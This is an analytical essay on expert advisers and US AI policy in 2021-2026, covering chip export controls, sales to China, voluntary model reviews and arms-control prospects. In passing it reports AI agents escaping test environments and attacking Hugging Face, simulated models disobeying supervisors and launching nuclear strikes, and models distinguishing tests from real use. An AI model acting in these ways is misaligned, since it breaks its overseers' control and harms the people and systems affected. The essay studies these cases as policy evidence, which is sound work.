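Some of the commission's staff entered government and took its ideas on export controls further. They joined colleagues from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, which had been studying since Trump's first term how to restrict China's access to chips. CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* pointed out that the United States already controlled many chip technologies but approved most licence applications.

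The argument for stricter controls, much of it set out by Chivvis (2026), in *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, ran as follows:

1. Developers train a large AI model by splitting an enormous calculation among thousands of chips. The chips have to be fast and to exchange results quickly.
2. Sullivan's staff expected AI to become more capable as developers used more computing power. They thought that a small restriction early on would therefore have a large effect later.
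3. China could not easily replace the chips it lost. Researchers at CSET and the commission had found that it lacked the expertise to build the necessary machines, which themselves relied on American technology.
4. If the United States blocked only chips, China could make its own with imported machines. If it blocked only machines, China could go on buying chips. It therefore had to block both.

This reasoning also undermined the commission's two-generation rule. Suppose each generation doubles a chip's speed. A country two generations behind needs four of its chips to match one American chip, so a government willing to pay for the extra chips and electricity can still train the same model. Under the old rule, the limit rose as American chips improved, and the ratio stayed at four to one. If the limit stayed fixed for three more generations, the ratio would rise to 32 to one.

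On 16 September 2022, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said that the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

The rules followed three weeks later. They restricted China's purchases of advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and its work on supercomputers. They also covered the equipment for making chips at or below 14 to 18 nanometres, according to *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* from CSIS, a Washington research organisation. The nanometre figure is a rough label for a manufacturing process, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called the rules the most expansive export control action in decades.

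### How the White House decided

Sullivan created a technology directorate at the National Security Council (NSC). Its senior director, Tarun Chhabra, came from CSET. Jason Matheny, CSET's director, took a post that spanned the NSC and OSTP. Chris McGuire, the commission's former director of research, joined the directorate and helped identify which parts of the chip supply chain the United States could block.

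These specialists did not need to see Biden regularly because they worked for Sullivan, who decided what reached the president, an advantage Oppenheimer's committee lacked in 1949. In Schneider's interview *Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan recalled that some of his staff had "no trouble banging on my door" to remind him of long-term issues such as chip controls.

Meanwhile, PCAST was advising on how to spend the $11 billion for research in the CHIPS Act. Its report that September concentrated on research, start-ups, education and the workforce (PCAST, 2022). William Dally, an Nvidia vice-president, was a member, so PCAST would have been an awkward place to discuss secret limits on Nvidia's sales.

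By summer 2021 the directorate had set out its approach in a strategy paper, which the NSC's most senior officials approved. A plan for the first controls was ready by the end of the year. Chivvis describes almost another year of argument, in which the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Energy sided with the NSC.

The Treasury was the most vocal opponent. Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, thought that China would catch up anyway, and that the United States would have more leverage if Chinese companies still depended on American technology. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department had to write and enforce the rules, tended to agree.

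Chipmakers also fought the controls, and one NSC official described lobbying by firms such as Nvidia as a "scorched-earth campaign". Chivvis doubts the companies' warnings because they had plenty of other customers and global chipmaking capacity was limited.

Biden sided with the NSC. He thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. The Treasury's argument was harder to put simply, because it meant accepting a danger now in return for leverage later. China then held military exercises after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. One official told Chivvis that the exercises "enabled us to pull the trigger".

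Opposition had delayed the controls and made them more cautious, but the administration still went ahead before its allies had agreed to similar rules. Allies mattered because Japan and the Netherlands also make chipmaking equipment. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), from CNAS, another Washington research organisation, discussed whether the administration should have spent longer winning its allies over.

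### Whether the specialists changed Sullivan's policy

Sullivan told Schneider that he had believed from the beginning that competition with China would define geopolitics. He also expected technology to be central to national security, so he created the directorate. He therefore chose advisers who would help him do what he already intended. Trump had earlier imposed chip restrictions on Chinese companies, and in 2019 had identified chipmaking equipment as a problem, as Ball (2025) reminded a House committee.

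The two-generation rule is better evidence of influence. In March 2021 a commission with many members worried about China still recommended keeping it. Within 18 months Sullivan had rejected it on technical grounds, because a rival could combine enough older chips to match newer ones. That argument came from people who studied computing power, and Sullivan, a lawyer, is unlikely to have reached it alone.

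In his September speech, Sullivan said that the sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine that year had shown export controls to be a "strategic asset" that could weaken an enemy. The sanctions may have made him more confident in export controls, but they cannot explain where the policy came from, since the NSC had approved the strategy paper months before the invasion.

The specialists probably gave Sullivan both a policy tool and a more ambitious goal. The main weakness in the evidence is that the 2021 paper is not public, and most of the account rests on interviews with officials who took part. Chhabra explained the same strategy at Brookings (2022) two weeks after Sullivan's speech, but the two men worked so closely that their public statements cannot show which of them had the idea first.

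### Advisers with something to gain

Critics of the commission said it would start an arms race and bring the military too close to private companies. Its members included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle, all of which sell cloud computing, and it recommended more public money for AI research and shared access to cloud computing. Schmidt was still an adviser to Google's parent company, Alphabet, for part of his time as chair. He left the Alphabet post in 2020, according to the South China Morning Post.

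The controls also raise the question of whether money influenced the advice. The NSC informally consulted leading AI companies when it assessed the risks, and those companies could benefit if Chinese rivals had fewer chips. Chhabra now heads national security policy at one of them, Anthropic, according to Schneider's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. But he came to the government from CSET, where researchers were already working on the case for controls, so his later job is weak evidence that money influenced his advice.

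The usual defence of company involvement is that companies now have much of the expertise. Kei Koizumi, the second most senior official at OSTP under Biden, told The Wire China that companies were "always an important input" and that Nvidia's representatives were "all over the White House". He regarded this as normal and said the administration also wanted to hear from civil society and other groups.

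The White House heard from both AI developers, which had reason to favour the controls, and Nvidia, which had reason to oppose them. In the strategic model, a leader learns more from two advisers with opposing biases than from two who share a bias. But officials developed the controls in relative secrecy, to keep China from learning how far they would go. As a result, few independent experts could check the policy's underlying claim that more computing power would keep producing more capable AI.

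### Loopholes and self-reliance

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argued that the 2022 rules relied too heavily on the specifications of individual chips. A company could adjust a chip to fall just below a limit and still sell a useful product. On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department responded with new tests based on a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether the company had designed or marketed it for data centres.

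Density is performance divided by the chip's area. Suppose the limit on total performance is 600 units and a banned chip scores 1,000. A designer could split it into two chips that score 500 each, and a customer could buy twice as many. Each half has the same density as the original, so a limit on density covers both. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the package as a signal to chip designers not to bother with fast chips for China, because "the rules will catch up".

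The limits on manufacturing also looked weaker in September 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the processor without the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. It used older machines and built up each fine pattern from several coarser exposures.

This method adds steps, and each step can spoil a chip. If 30 extra steps each succeeded 98% of the time, for example, only about 55% of the chips would survive. SMIC could therefore produce advanced chips but still struggle to make large numbers of them cheaply. The phone appeared less than a year after the controls, so SMIC had probably bought much of the equipment before they took effect.

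Some critics wanted tighter rules. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that Chinese companies disguised their identities to keep buying American equipment. Ball told Congress in 2025 that the controls on chipmaking tools still had "large gaps".

Others thought the controls had backfired. CSIS warned in 2022 that they would probably make Beijing push harder for self-reliance, as the Treasury had feared. Four years later, The Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* claimed that this had happened, citing Huawei's expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, up from $7.5 billion. The article is partisan, and rising sales do not show how good the chips are or how much Huawei would have sold without the controls.

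China's drive for self-reliance also began earlier. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* argues that the decisive moment for its leaders was April 2018, when the Trump administration imposed extremely strict export controls. If so, Biden's advisers accelerated a policy that China would have pursued anyway. The Treasury's hope of keeping China dependent would also have been less realistic than it seemed, though more sales might still have delayed China's move to self-reliance.

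By 2026 the first half of the Treasury's forecast looked right, since China was buying more of its own chips. The second half, that China would become about as capable, was less clear. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) put the best Chinese chips about five years behind the leading ones. Koizumi, a former Biden official, thought that Chinese basic research in AI was rapidly catching up with American research, if not overtaking it, and controls on chips could do little about that. He conceded that the case against the controls was "a legitimate alternate view" that might be true, but he still worried about what the Chinese military could do with the best chips.

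### A rule that the next president could relax

The NSC's specialists could get their policy adopted without a vote in Congress because the Commerce Department already had the power to restrict exports. The administration tightened the rules again in 2024. Near the end of Biden's term, it issued the Diffusion Rule, part of an effort to keep large clusters of advanced chips in countries that Washington trusted. Koizumi said the rule came so late because the assessments took time.

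Trump had the same power, and his administration later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. The commission's chip subsidies had taken years of bargaining in Congress but were harder to undo. Koizumi complained that the new administration had undercut the CHIPS Act, but it had not tried to repeal the law.

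## Advisers to President Trump on AI, 2025 to December 2026

Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025 and took much of his advice on AI from investors and the heads of technology companies. They wanted the rest of the world to depend on American technology, and some thought this meant selling chips to China. By September 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies were talking about slower development, and one of them wanted a law to enforce it. Trump listened to the companies but refused to slow them down.

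### The advisers and their access

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was in charge of Trump's AI policy and was informally called his "AI czar". Sriram Krishnan, a venture capitalist and former technology executive, worked under him. Michael Kratsios was the president's science adviser. Sacks has a law degree and Kratsios a degree in politics, and none of the three had worked as a research scientist. James Killian, the first person to hold Kratsios's post, had not worked as one either, but he had a committee of scientists who could check what the agencies told him.

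Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, knew the technology much better. He first met Trump at the White House in January 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO amid affair scandal and spy allegations*. Huang later said on a podcast that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had phoned him soon after the administration took office, called him a "national treasure" and offered him direct access to the president. He also said the administration had always been available when he called, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal*. Huang wanted to sell chips to China, and Nvidia would profit if Trump agreed.

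OpenAI had reached Trump even earlier, in June 2024, when two of its executives showed him Sora, its video generator, during the election campaign. Trump asked what would happen if a foreign enemy used AI to impersonate him, and they assured him that techniques such as watermarking could reduce the danger. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* describes the meeting without mentioning any independent expert. Eisenhower was in a similar position in 1957, when three scientists with ties to a weapons laboratory told him that more tests would produce clean bombs.

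### Market share as the goal

Krishnan explained the administration's aim at a conference covered in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. He said the race was about the whole "stack" of chips, models and applications, and the United States would win if most of the world used the American stack. "The metric is market share", he said. He suggested measuring it by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models process, but tokens processed on Chinese systems would be hard to count.

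The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 adopted this aim. Sacks and Kratsios signed its introduction with Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The plan proposed exporting American chips, models and applications to allies as complete packages. It also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls, so it did not settle how much to sell to China.

Biden's advisers had wanted the largest possible lead in computing power. Their approach and Krishnan's both favour selling to allies, but can lead to opposite policies on China. Suppose Nvidia sells 100 chips to a Chinese company. If the company would otherwise have bought equally powerful chips from Huawei, the sale adds nothing to China's computing power and costs Huawei revenue. If Huawei has no more chips to sell, all 100 add to China's computing power and Huawei loses no sales. The best policy therefore depends partly on how many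 good chips China can make, which engineers could help to estimate.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued at the same conference that selling China even chips that were a generation or more old was self-defeating, because they would help Chinese companies improve models that compete with American ones. Krishnan replied that the sales would deprive Huawei of money and slow its progress. His argument is stronger if Huawei has more unsold chips. China had just told its own technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, and Axios suggested that Beijing might have accepted Krishnan's argument. Axios also noted that the administration was demanding a share of chipmakers' revenue from China, which left them less money to compete.

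### Nvidia's sales to China

On 8 December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, the company's second-best AI chip, to China. The next month the Commerce Department published a rule that let it consider applications case by case if sellers met extra security requirements. By 11 May 2026 it had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number the two companies had asked to sell.

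Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. The approved chips were not necessarily sold. In November Nvidia said it had made only limited shipments and had stopped sending H200s to China.

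Trump later said he wanted to sell China only "older chips". This is close to the two-generation rule that Jake Sullivan abandoned in 2022 and has the same weakness, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

The sales also did little to increase American market share in China. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November that China was ordering few H200s. The United States does not need China's consent to withhold chips, but it cannot gain market share there if the Chinese government tells companies to buy from Huawei. Krishnan's strategy therefore depended on China's willingness to buy American chips, and China had its own reasons to become self-sufficient.

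Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. One supplier was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of diverting chips to China. Bessent said the Treasury, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put it on a trade blacklist, and he accused the Commerce Department of obstructing them. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing.

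On 12 November 2026 Huang resigned after admitting to an affair with a former head of Megaspeed. American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denied. Four days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China and several other countries now had to identify their end users. Exporters also needed more licences to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

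According to VOA's Ukrainian service, the department wrote the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chip suppliers now needed permission to sell to data centres that rented Chinese companies computing power above a threshold equivalent to about 330 advanced Nvidia chips. The department had earlier approved more than 450 times that number of chips for Tencent alone, though the threshold may refer to faster chips. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, attributed the rule to the scandal around Huang.

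The Treasury led the opposition to chip controls under Biden's Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, but her successor, Bessent, wanted tighter controls. The department's permanent interests therefore cannot explain its position. The bureaucratic account explains the delay better, because the Commerce Department controlled the blacklist and could hold up a decision that other departments wanted.

Eight days after Huang resigned, Trump still defended selling older chips and repeated Krishnan's argument. "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," he said, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the same day that no further restrictions on the older chips were needed. By then the policy evidently did not need Huang's daily support, although eight days is a short time and Trump also said he would accept selling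 no chips to China at all.

Trump also publicly called for Nvidia to reinstate Huang, and Vice President JD Vance urged the board to do so. Nvidia reappointed Huang on 23 November, and Trump said the board had "decided to do what we wanted them to do", according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had no evidence Huang had broken the law, according to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026). Hours after the reinstatement, the Commerce Department posted its decision to blacklist Megaspeed and six other entities, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

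### The order of June 2026

Trump's advisers also disagreed about the safety of American models. The Straits Times reconstructed the dispute from anonymous interviews, so some of the sources may have been defending their own side. Its account runs as follows:

1. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its model Mythos was adept at finding unknown weaknesses in computer systems, and said that it could share the model only with trusted partners.
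2. Bessent called in Wall Street leaders to hear how exposed their companies were. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, kept in touch with security experts whom the model had alarmed. Both men wanted stronger protections.
3. Some officials, including Vance, suggested using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies disclose information and work with security agencies.
4. Officials drafted an executive order that would have compelled companies to share their models with the government before release.
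5. Late in the drafting, Sacks telephoned Trump to stop a version that he thought too restrictive. Trump dropped it in mid-May and told reporters that it "could have been a blocker".
6. On 2 June Trump signed a compromise. The government would review models up to 30 days before release, but companies would decide whether to submit them.

Sacks argued that almost any rules would concentrate power in a few large AI companies and help China overtake the United States. He also thought that existing liability law gave companies enough reason to prevent harm. Kratsios sided with Sacks. Liability is a weak safeguard against the risk Anthropic had described, because a victim may be unable to trace a cyberattack to a particular model, and the damage could exceed what any company can pay.

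A telephone call from Sacks apparently outweighed the work of a cabinet secretary and the official responsible for cybersecurity. Sacks had direct access to Trump and was asking him to leave things as they were, which needed no budget or new office. Trump already disliked restrictions on the industry, so the call probably did not change his general view, but it did change the order, which officials had drafted with compulsory sharing before Sacks intervened.

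Neither side had an eminent scientist to argue its case. Cairncross was a long-time Republican Party official, and senators questioned his lack of cybersecurity experience when Trump nominated him. The administration had technical staff at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, but the published accounts do not show that any of them spoke to Trump. Much of the alarming information came from Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its products, so officials who disliked the company had a reason to distrust its warning.

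Sacks's victory in June proved incomplete. Within weeks the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic after a dispute over the safety of Mythos and Fable, a related consumer model. Bessent had first tried to persuade the company to withdraw both models. Lutnick lifted the controls in early July, but by then Anthropic and OpenAI were treating the voluntary reviews as compulsory. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the government had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Although the advocates of compulsory sharing had lost the argument over the order, they got much of what they wanted from these three companies.

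### The appeals for a slower pace

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts software and AI models. Members of both parties in Congress protested, and in September people inside the industry began calling for restraint. An Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that AI could threaten human existence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company was considering slowing down and hoped its rivals would too.

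On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry had to slow the development of new models. He thought the best way to do this was to regulate every American company at the frontier, because regulation would also bind those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". He also called for global coordination.

Two days earlier, reporters had asked Trump whether he was concerned that AI could cause human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied. He worried instead about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind.

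Amodei had dinner with Trump on 27 September. Two days later he joined the heads of Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies for lunch at the White House. Trump put Huang on his right and Elon Musk on his left, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. The day before the lunch, OpenAI had announced it was delaying its latest model because its researchers had safety concerns. Trump nevertheless promised on the day of the lunch never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

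### Why access did not bring assent

Amodei had the kind of access that Leo Szilard never got in 1945, but so did people who disagreed with him. Huo reports in *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown, while Nvidia and Meta did not support one and opposed excessive regulation. Trump could choose to believe the executives whose advice suited him. He kept to his plans, as sceptics about expert influence would expect of a leader whose advisers disagree.

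Calvert's and Myers's work suggests that the warnings should still have carried unusual weight, because Amodei and Altman ran companies that made money from AI and so seemed to be arguing against their own interests. But Sacks had told Trump that regulation would favour a few large AI companies, and theirs were among the largest. A leader who believed this would discount their warnings.

Suppose a president thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious. He expects the head of an AI company to ask for regulation 80% of the time if it is serious and 10% of the time if it is not. If he hears such a request, he should raise his estimate to about 67%. But if he thinks companies want regulation to keep out competitors, he might expect them to ask for it 60% of the time even when the danger is not serious. The same request should then raise his estimate only to 25%.

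The companies could have reduced this suspicion by giving something up. OpenAI's delayed release was more persuasive than a speech because it cost the company sales, but a president could also see it as evidence that companies can police themselves. Independent scientists with nothing to sell would have been harder to dismiss. Eisenhower could get advice from such scientists through PSAC, whereas Trump heard about the danger largely from people with competing products.

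Trump's view of the race also made him less willing to listen. He saw the American lead as a reason not to cooperate with China, saying that he "didn't want to do anything, because we're leading". Nixon had likewise been unwilling to give up multiple warheads while the United States led in them. If the United States was a year ahead in AI, it could spend several months on safety and still be ahead. But slowing down also threatened hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and Trump would have had to accept that cost before anyone could show him that it had prevented a disaster.

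### The accord of 29 September

Trump offered the companies self-regulation instead. On the day of the lunch, he and six companies signed what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement. "Super intelligence" was the name that Trump now wanted the government to use for AI. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the companies promised to do the following:

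- set up strong internal controls to monitor what their models can do
- create internal teams for this work
- work with independent outside auditors
- appoint an independent committee to oversee the teams

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord was one page long and had no penalties or timetable. Amodei had wanted regulation because some companies might not cooperate voluntarily, and the accord did not address that problem.

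Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office and helped carry out the policy, rejected the charge that the accord was toothless. He argued that outside audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law. A company that misled investors about its controls could face lawsuits. But securities law mainly protects investors, so a company could accurately disclose a dangerous practice and continue it. Kupor's stronger argument was that Congress might write fixed rules based on knowledge that would soon be out of date. That risk is a better reason for making rules easy to revise than for having no rules.

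### The channel with China

Trump was unwilling to cooperate much with China, but he agreed to talk. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The channel could help if, for example, an escaped AI agent attacked Chinese computers and Beijing had to decide whether the American government was responsible. It did not require either country to slow down, so Trump could accept it without accepting Amodei's argument.

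Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), suggests that their public positions were far apart. According to VOA, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good".

The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of superintelligence. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them. The guardrails may have included the understanding about human involvement in military decisions that Bessent described that day. The two presidents planned to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

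This was a change from September, when Trump had said he had no concerns about extinction. No published account attributes the change to an adviser. A more obvious explanation is a run of technology failures in November that stopped air travel nationwide, interrupted Microsoft's email services and disrupted the National Security Agency's network. Many people who had never read Amodei's essay would have noticed these failures. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* attributed a string of outages to patches for weaknesses that AI had found. The administration's top intelligence official attributed the failures to separate maintenance and technical changes and said they were not a coordinated attack.

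### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force:

| Member | Government post |
|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | director of national intelligence |
| Andrew Ferguson | chairman of the Federal Trade Commission |
| Emil Michael | chief technology officer at the Pentagon |
| Scott Kupor | director of the federal personnel office |

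Clayton led the group and became the new AI czar. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group was to coordinate federal policy and consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations. It reported to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, but Stan notes that it had no legal authority or budget of its own.

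None of the four is an AI researcher. They had useful experience of intelligence, business regulation, defence technology and start-up investment, and they could ask scientists for help. But scientists would have to go through them to reach the president, and the four would have to judge which scientists to believe. PSAC's members were mostly scientists, who could question one another as well as the agencies.

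The members also had different aims. Curi reports that Michael, like Sacks, was wary of rules that might slow development or reduce competition, while Bessent and Wiles had worked privately for some oversight. Ferguson was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from their test environments. His inquiry could give the group evidence that the companies would rather not share, but it might also make them more guarded in meetings.

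Trump gave the group 120 days, which end on 1 February 2027 if they began with his announcement. Kupor said that one result might be to divide the regulation of AI among existing agencies. Each agency could then use its knowledge of its own industry, such as energy or finance, but the danger of a model escaping while its developer is still testing it falls outside those industries.

On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies that had signed the accord. CNA reports the dates that the White House announced:

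- By 31 December 2026 each company would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models.
- By 31 January 2027 it would have minimum standards for internal controls in place.
- By the same day it would "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it was complying.

The monitoring was meant to ensure that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways", as OpenAI's agents had done in July. The meeting added a schedule and a more definite purpose to a vague promise. The White House did not announce a common standard for the controls or a penalty for missing a date. By this count, the task force's term would end one day after the last two deadlines, leaving it almost no time to find out whether the companies had met them. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel had described the same weakness in temporary panels,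 which disband while the problem remains.

The officials also repeated a government assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies were not "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography that keeps data secure. In its announcement, the White House did not say who had made the assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether independent cryptographers had checked it or officials had relied on the companies.

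### New gatekeepers and a new Congress

Two of the people who had favoured more oversight lost their posts that autumn. By 19 November Stephen Miller had replaced Wiles as chief of staff, and Cairncross was no longer cyber director. A source close to the White House told Reuters that Cairncross had been "fired", according to The Straits Times' *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism*. White House officials told reporters that he lacked the technical credentials for the job. His successor, Kirsten Davies, had run cybersecurity for large companies and was chief information officer at the Pentagon.

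Cairncross lacked those credentials when Trump appointed him, so the outages, or his clashes with colleagues and technology companies, may have mattered more. The change could still improve the advice Trump receives on hacking. Its effect on AI policy will depend partly on Miller, who as chief of staff can influence which arguments reach the president.

In the midterm elections of 3 November, Democrats won control of Congress from January 2027. Hanson (2026) notes in *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* that Trump's nominees will then need Democratic votes in the Senate. Democrats will also be able to hold hearings and demand documents, though Trump can veto their bills. Their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, promised to investigate any wrongdoing by the administration, Huang or other Nvidia executives. Three House committees had already arranged to interview Huang about the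 scandal.

Chip controls are the most likely subject for a new law because both parties have supported them. In January 2026 the House, then under Republican control, passed a bill to restrict remote access to American chips, ten months before the Commerce Department issued its own rule. There is less sign that the parties agree on slowing AI development. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about the risk of losing control of superintelligence. Meta had opposed a coordinated slowdown two months earlier. After the essay appeared, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

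## Whether AI researchers can do what nuclear scientists did for arms control

The company heads who urged Trump to slow AI development in 2026 had access to him, but they also had commercial interests. Nuclear arms control drew on scientists from universities and government laboratories, who worked out how to detect a rival's tests, explained why missile defences could make war more likely, and met Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences. AI researchers could try to do similar work for limits on military AI or frontier models, but governments do not own this technology and inspectors cannot yet measure its most important properties.

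### Belfield's conditions, six years on

Belfield's 2020 assessment of the AI community included engineers, students and campaigners as well as researchers. This community had helped to put autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, on the agenda of international talks. In 2018, 50 researchers pledged to boycott a South Korean university because of its work with an arms company, and the university soon said it would not develop autonomous weapons. The same year, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Maven, a Pentagon AI project, and Google did not renew the contract.

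Belfield thought the researchers succeeded partly because officials respected their expertise and companies could not easily replace them. He judged that Cross's five conditions for expert influence were favourable and expected most to remain so. By late 2026 the conditions were more mixed.

| Condition | Belfield's judgement in 2020 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain and politically salient issue | Met, though the novelty would fade | Met more strongly, after AI agents attacked real organisations |
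| Access to decision-makers | Good and likely to last | Very good for company heads, less clear for other researchers |
| Suits technical treatment | Met, with respected data on bias and errors | Better data on hacking ability, little on whether a model will stay under control |
| Early or technocratic phase | Met, but the window might shrink | Late for chip controls, early for rules on loss of control |
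| Cohesion and standing | Fairly cohesive, with doubts about military work | High standing, but open splits over military work and slowing down |

Access to government has grown most for the heads of AI companies. On 28 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the scientist who chairs Google DeepMind, how worried they were about the pace of progress. Both men know the technology well, but they also lead rival companies.

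Belfield was unsure whether researchers would stay united over military work, and they have not. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that several prominent AI companies now partner with defence contractors. The companies also disagree about slowing AI development.

Belfield expected researchers' opportunities to influence policy to shrink but not disappear, because new AI abilities would keep raising new problems. That has proved about right. By late 2026, the United States had controlled chip sales for four years and Trump had chosen self-regulation. But in November, Chinese and American officials were still working out which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. Cross expects experts to influence technical details of this kind.

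The researchers' bargaining power may not last. Burnham warned on 30 November that AI development could soon involve little or no human work. If he is right, companies will have less to fear from employees who refuse to take part.

### What arms control would need from researchers

Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, argue that arms-control specialists cannot write or check an agreement on military AI without AI researchers, because nobody has yet defined what inspectors should look for.

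One comparison is with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and experts on both sides could check the result. No instrument can show whether an AI model would escalate a crisis. Some researchers are trying to work out what happens inside a model, but they have not produced evidence that the whole field would accept.

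Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In later simulations with 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. Simulations are weak evidence of what a real military system would do, but inspectors could use them to help decide what to test for.

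Even a good test of an AI model may miss a dangerous ability, because the model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Missile inspectors don't face this problem, since a missile emits the same neutrons whether or not an inspector is present.

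Seven years earlier, Maas (2019) reached a similar view of the researchers' role in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, arguing from nuclear history that organised expert communities can be effective catalysts for arms control. He also thought many military uses of AI would remain prone to "normal accidents", which complex systems can produce without any gross error, so he considered assurances of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. If he is right, the understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen about keeping humans involved in military decisions would leave much of the danger in place.

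*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributes success in arms control to desirability as well as feasibility. Researchers can make an agreement easier to verify, but this does not make a weapon less valuable to the armed forces. Nixon, for example, did not halt MIRV tests even though each side could have monitored a ban from a distance.

AI and nuclear specialists have begun to work together. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, which was founded by Manhattan Project veterans, brought specialists from both fields to a roundtable, which it describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

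### Disagreement and company pay

Leading AI scientists disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research led to today's systems, fear that AI could escape human control. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. In a review of 43 works on the analogy between AI and nuclear technology, Hatz found several authors who contrast this disagreement with the unified response to Hiroshima.

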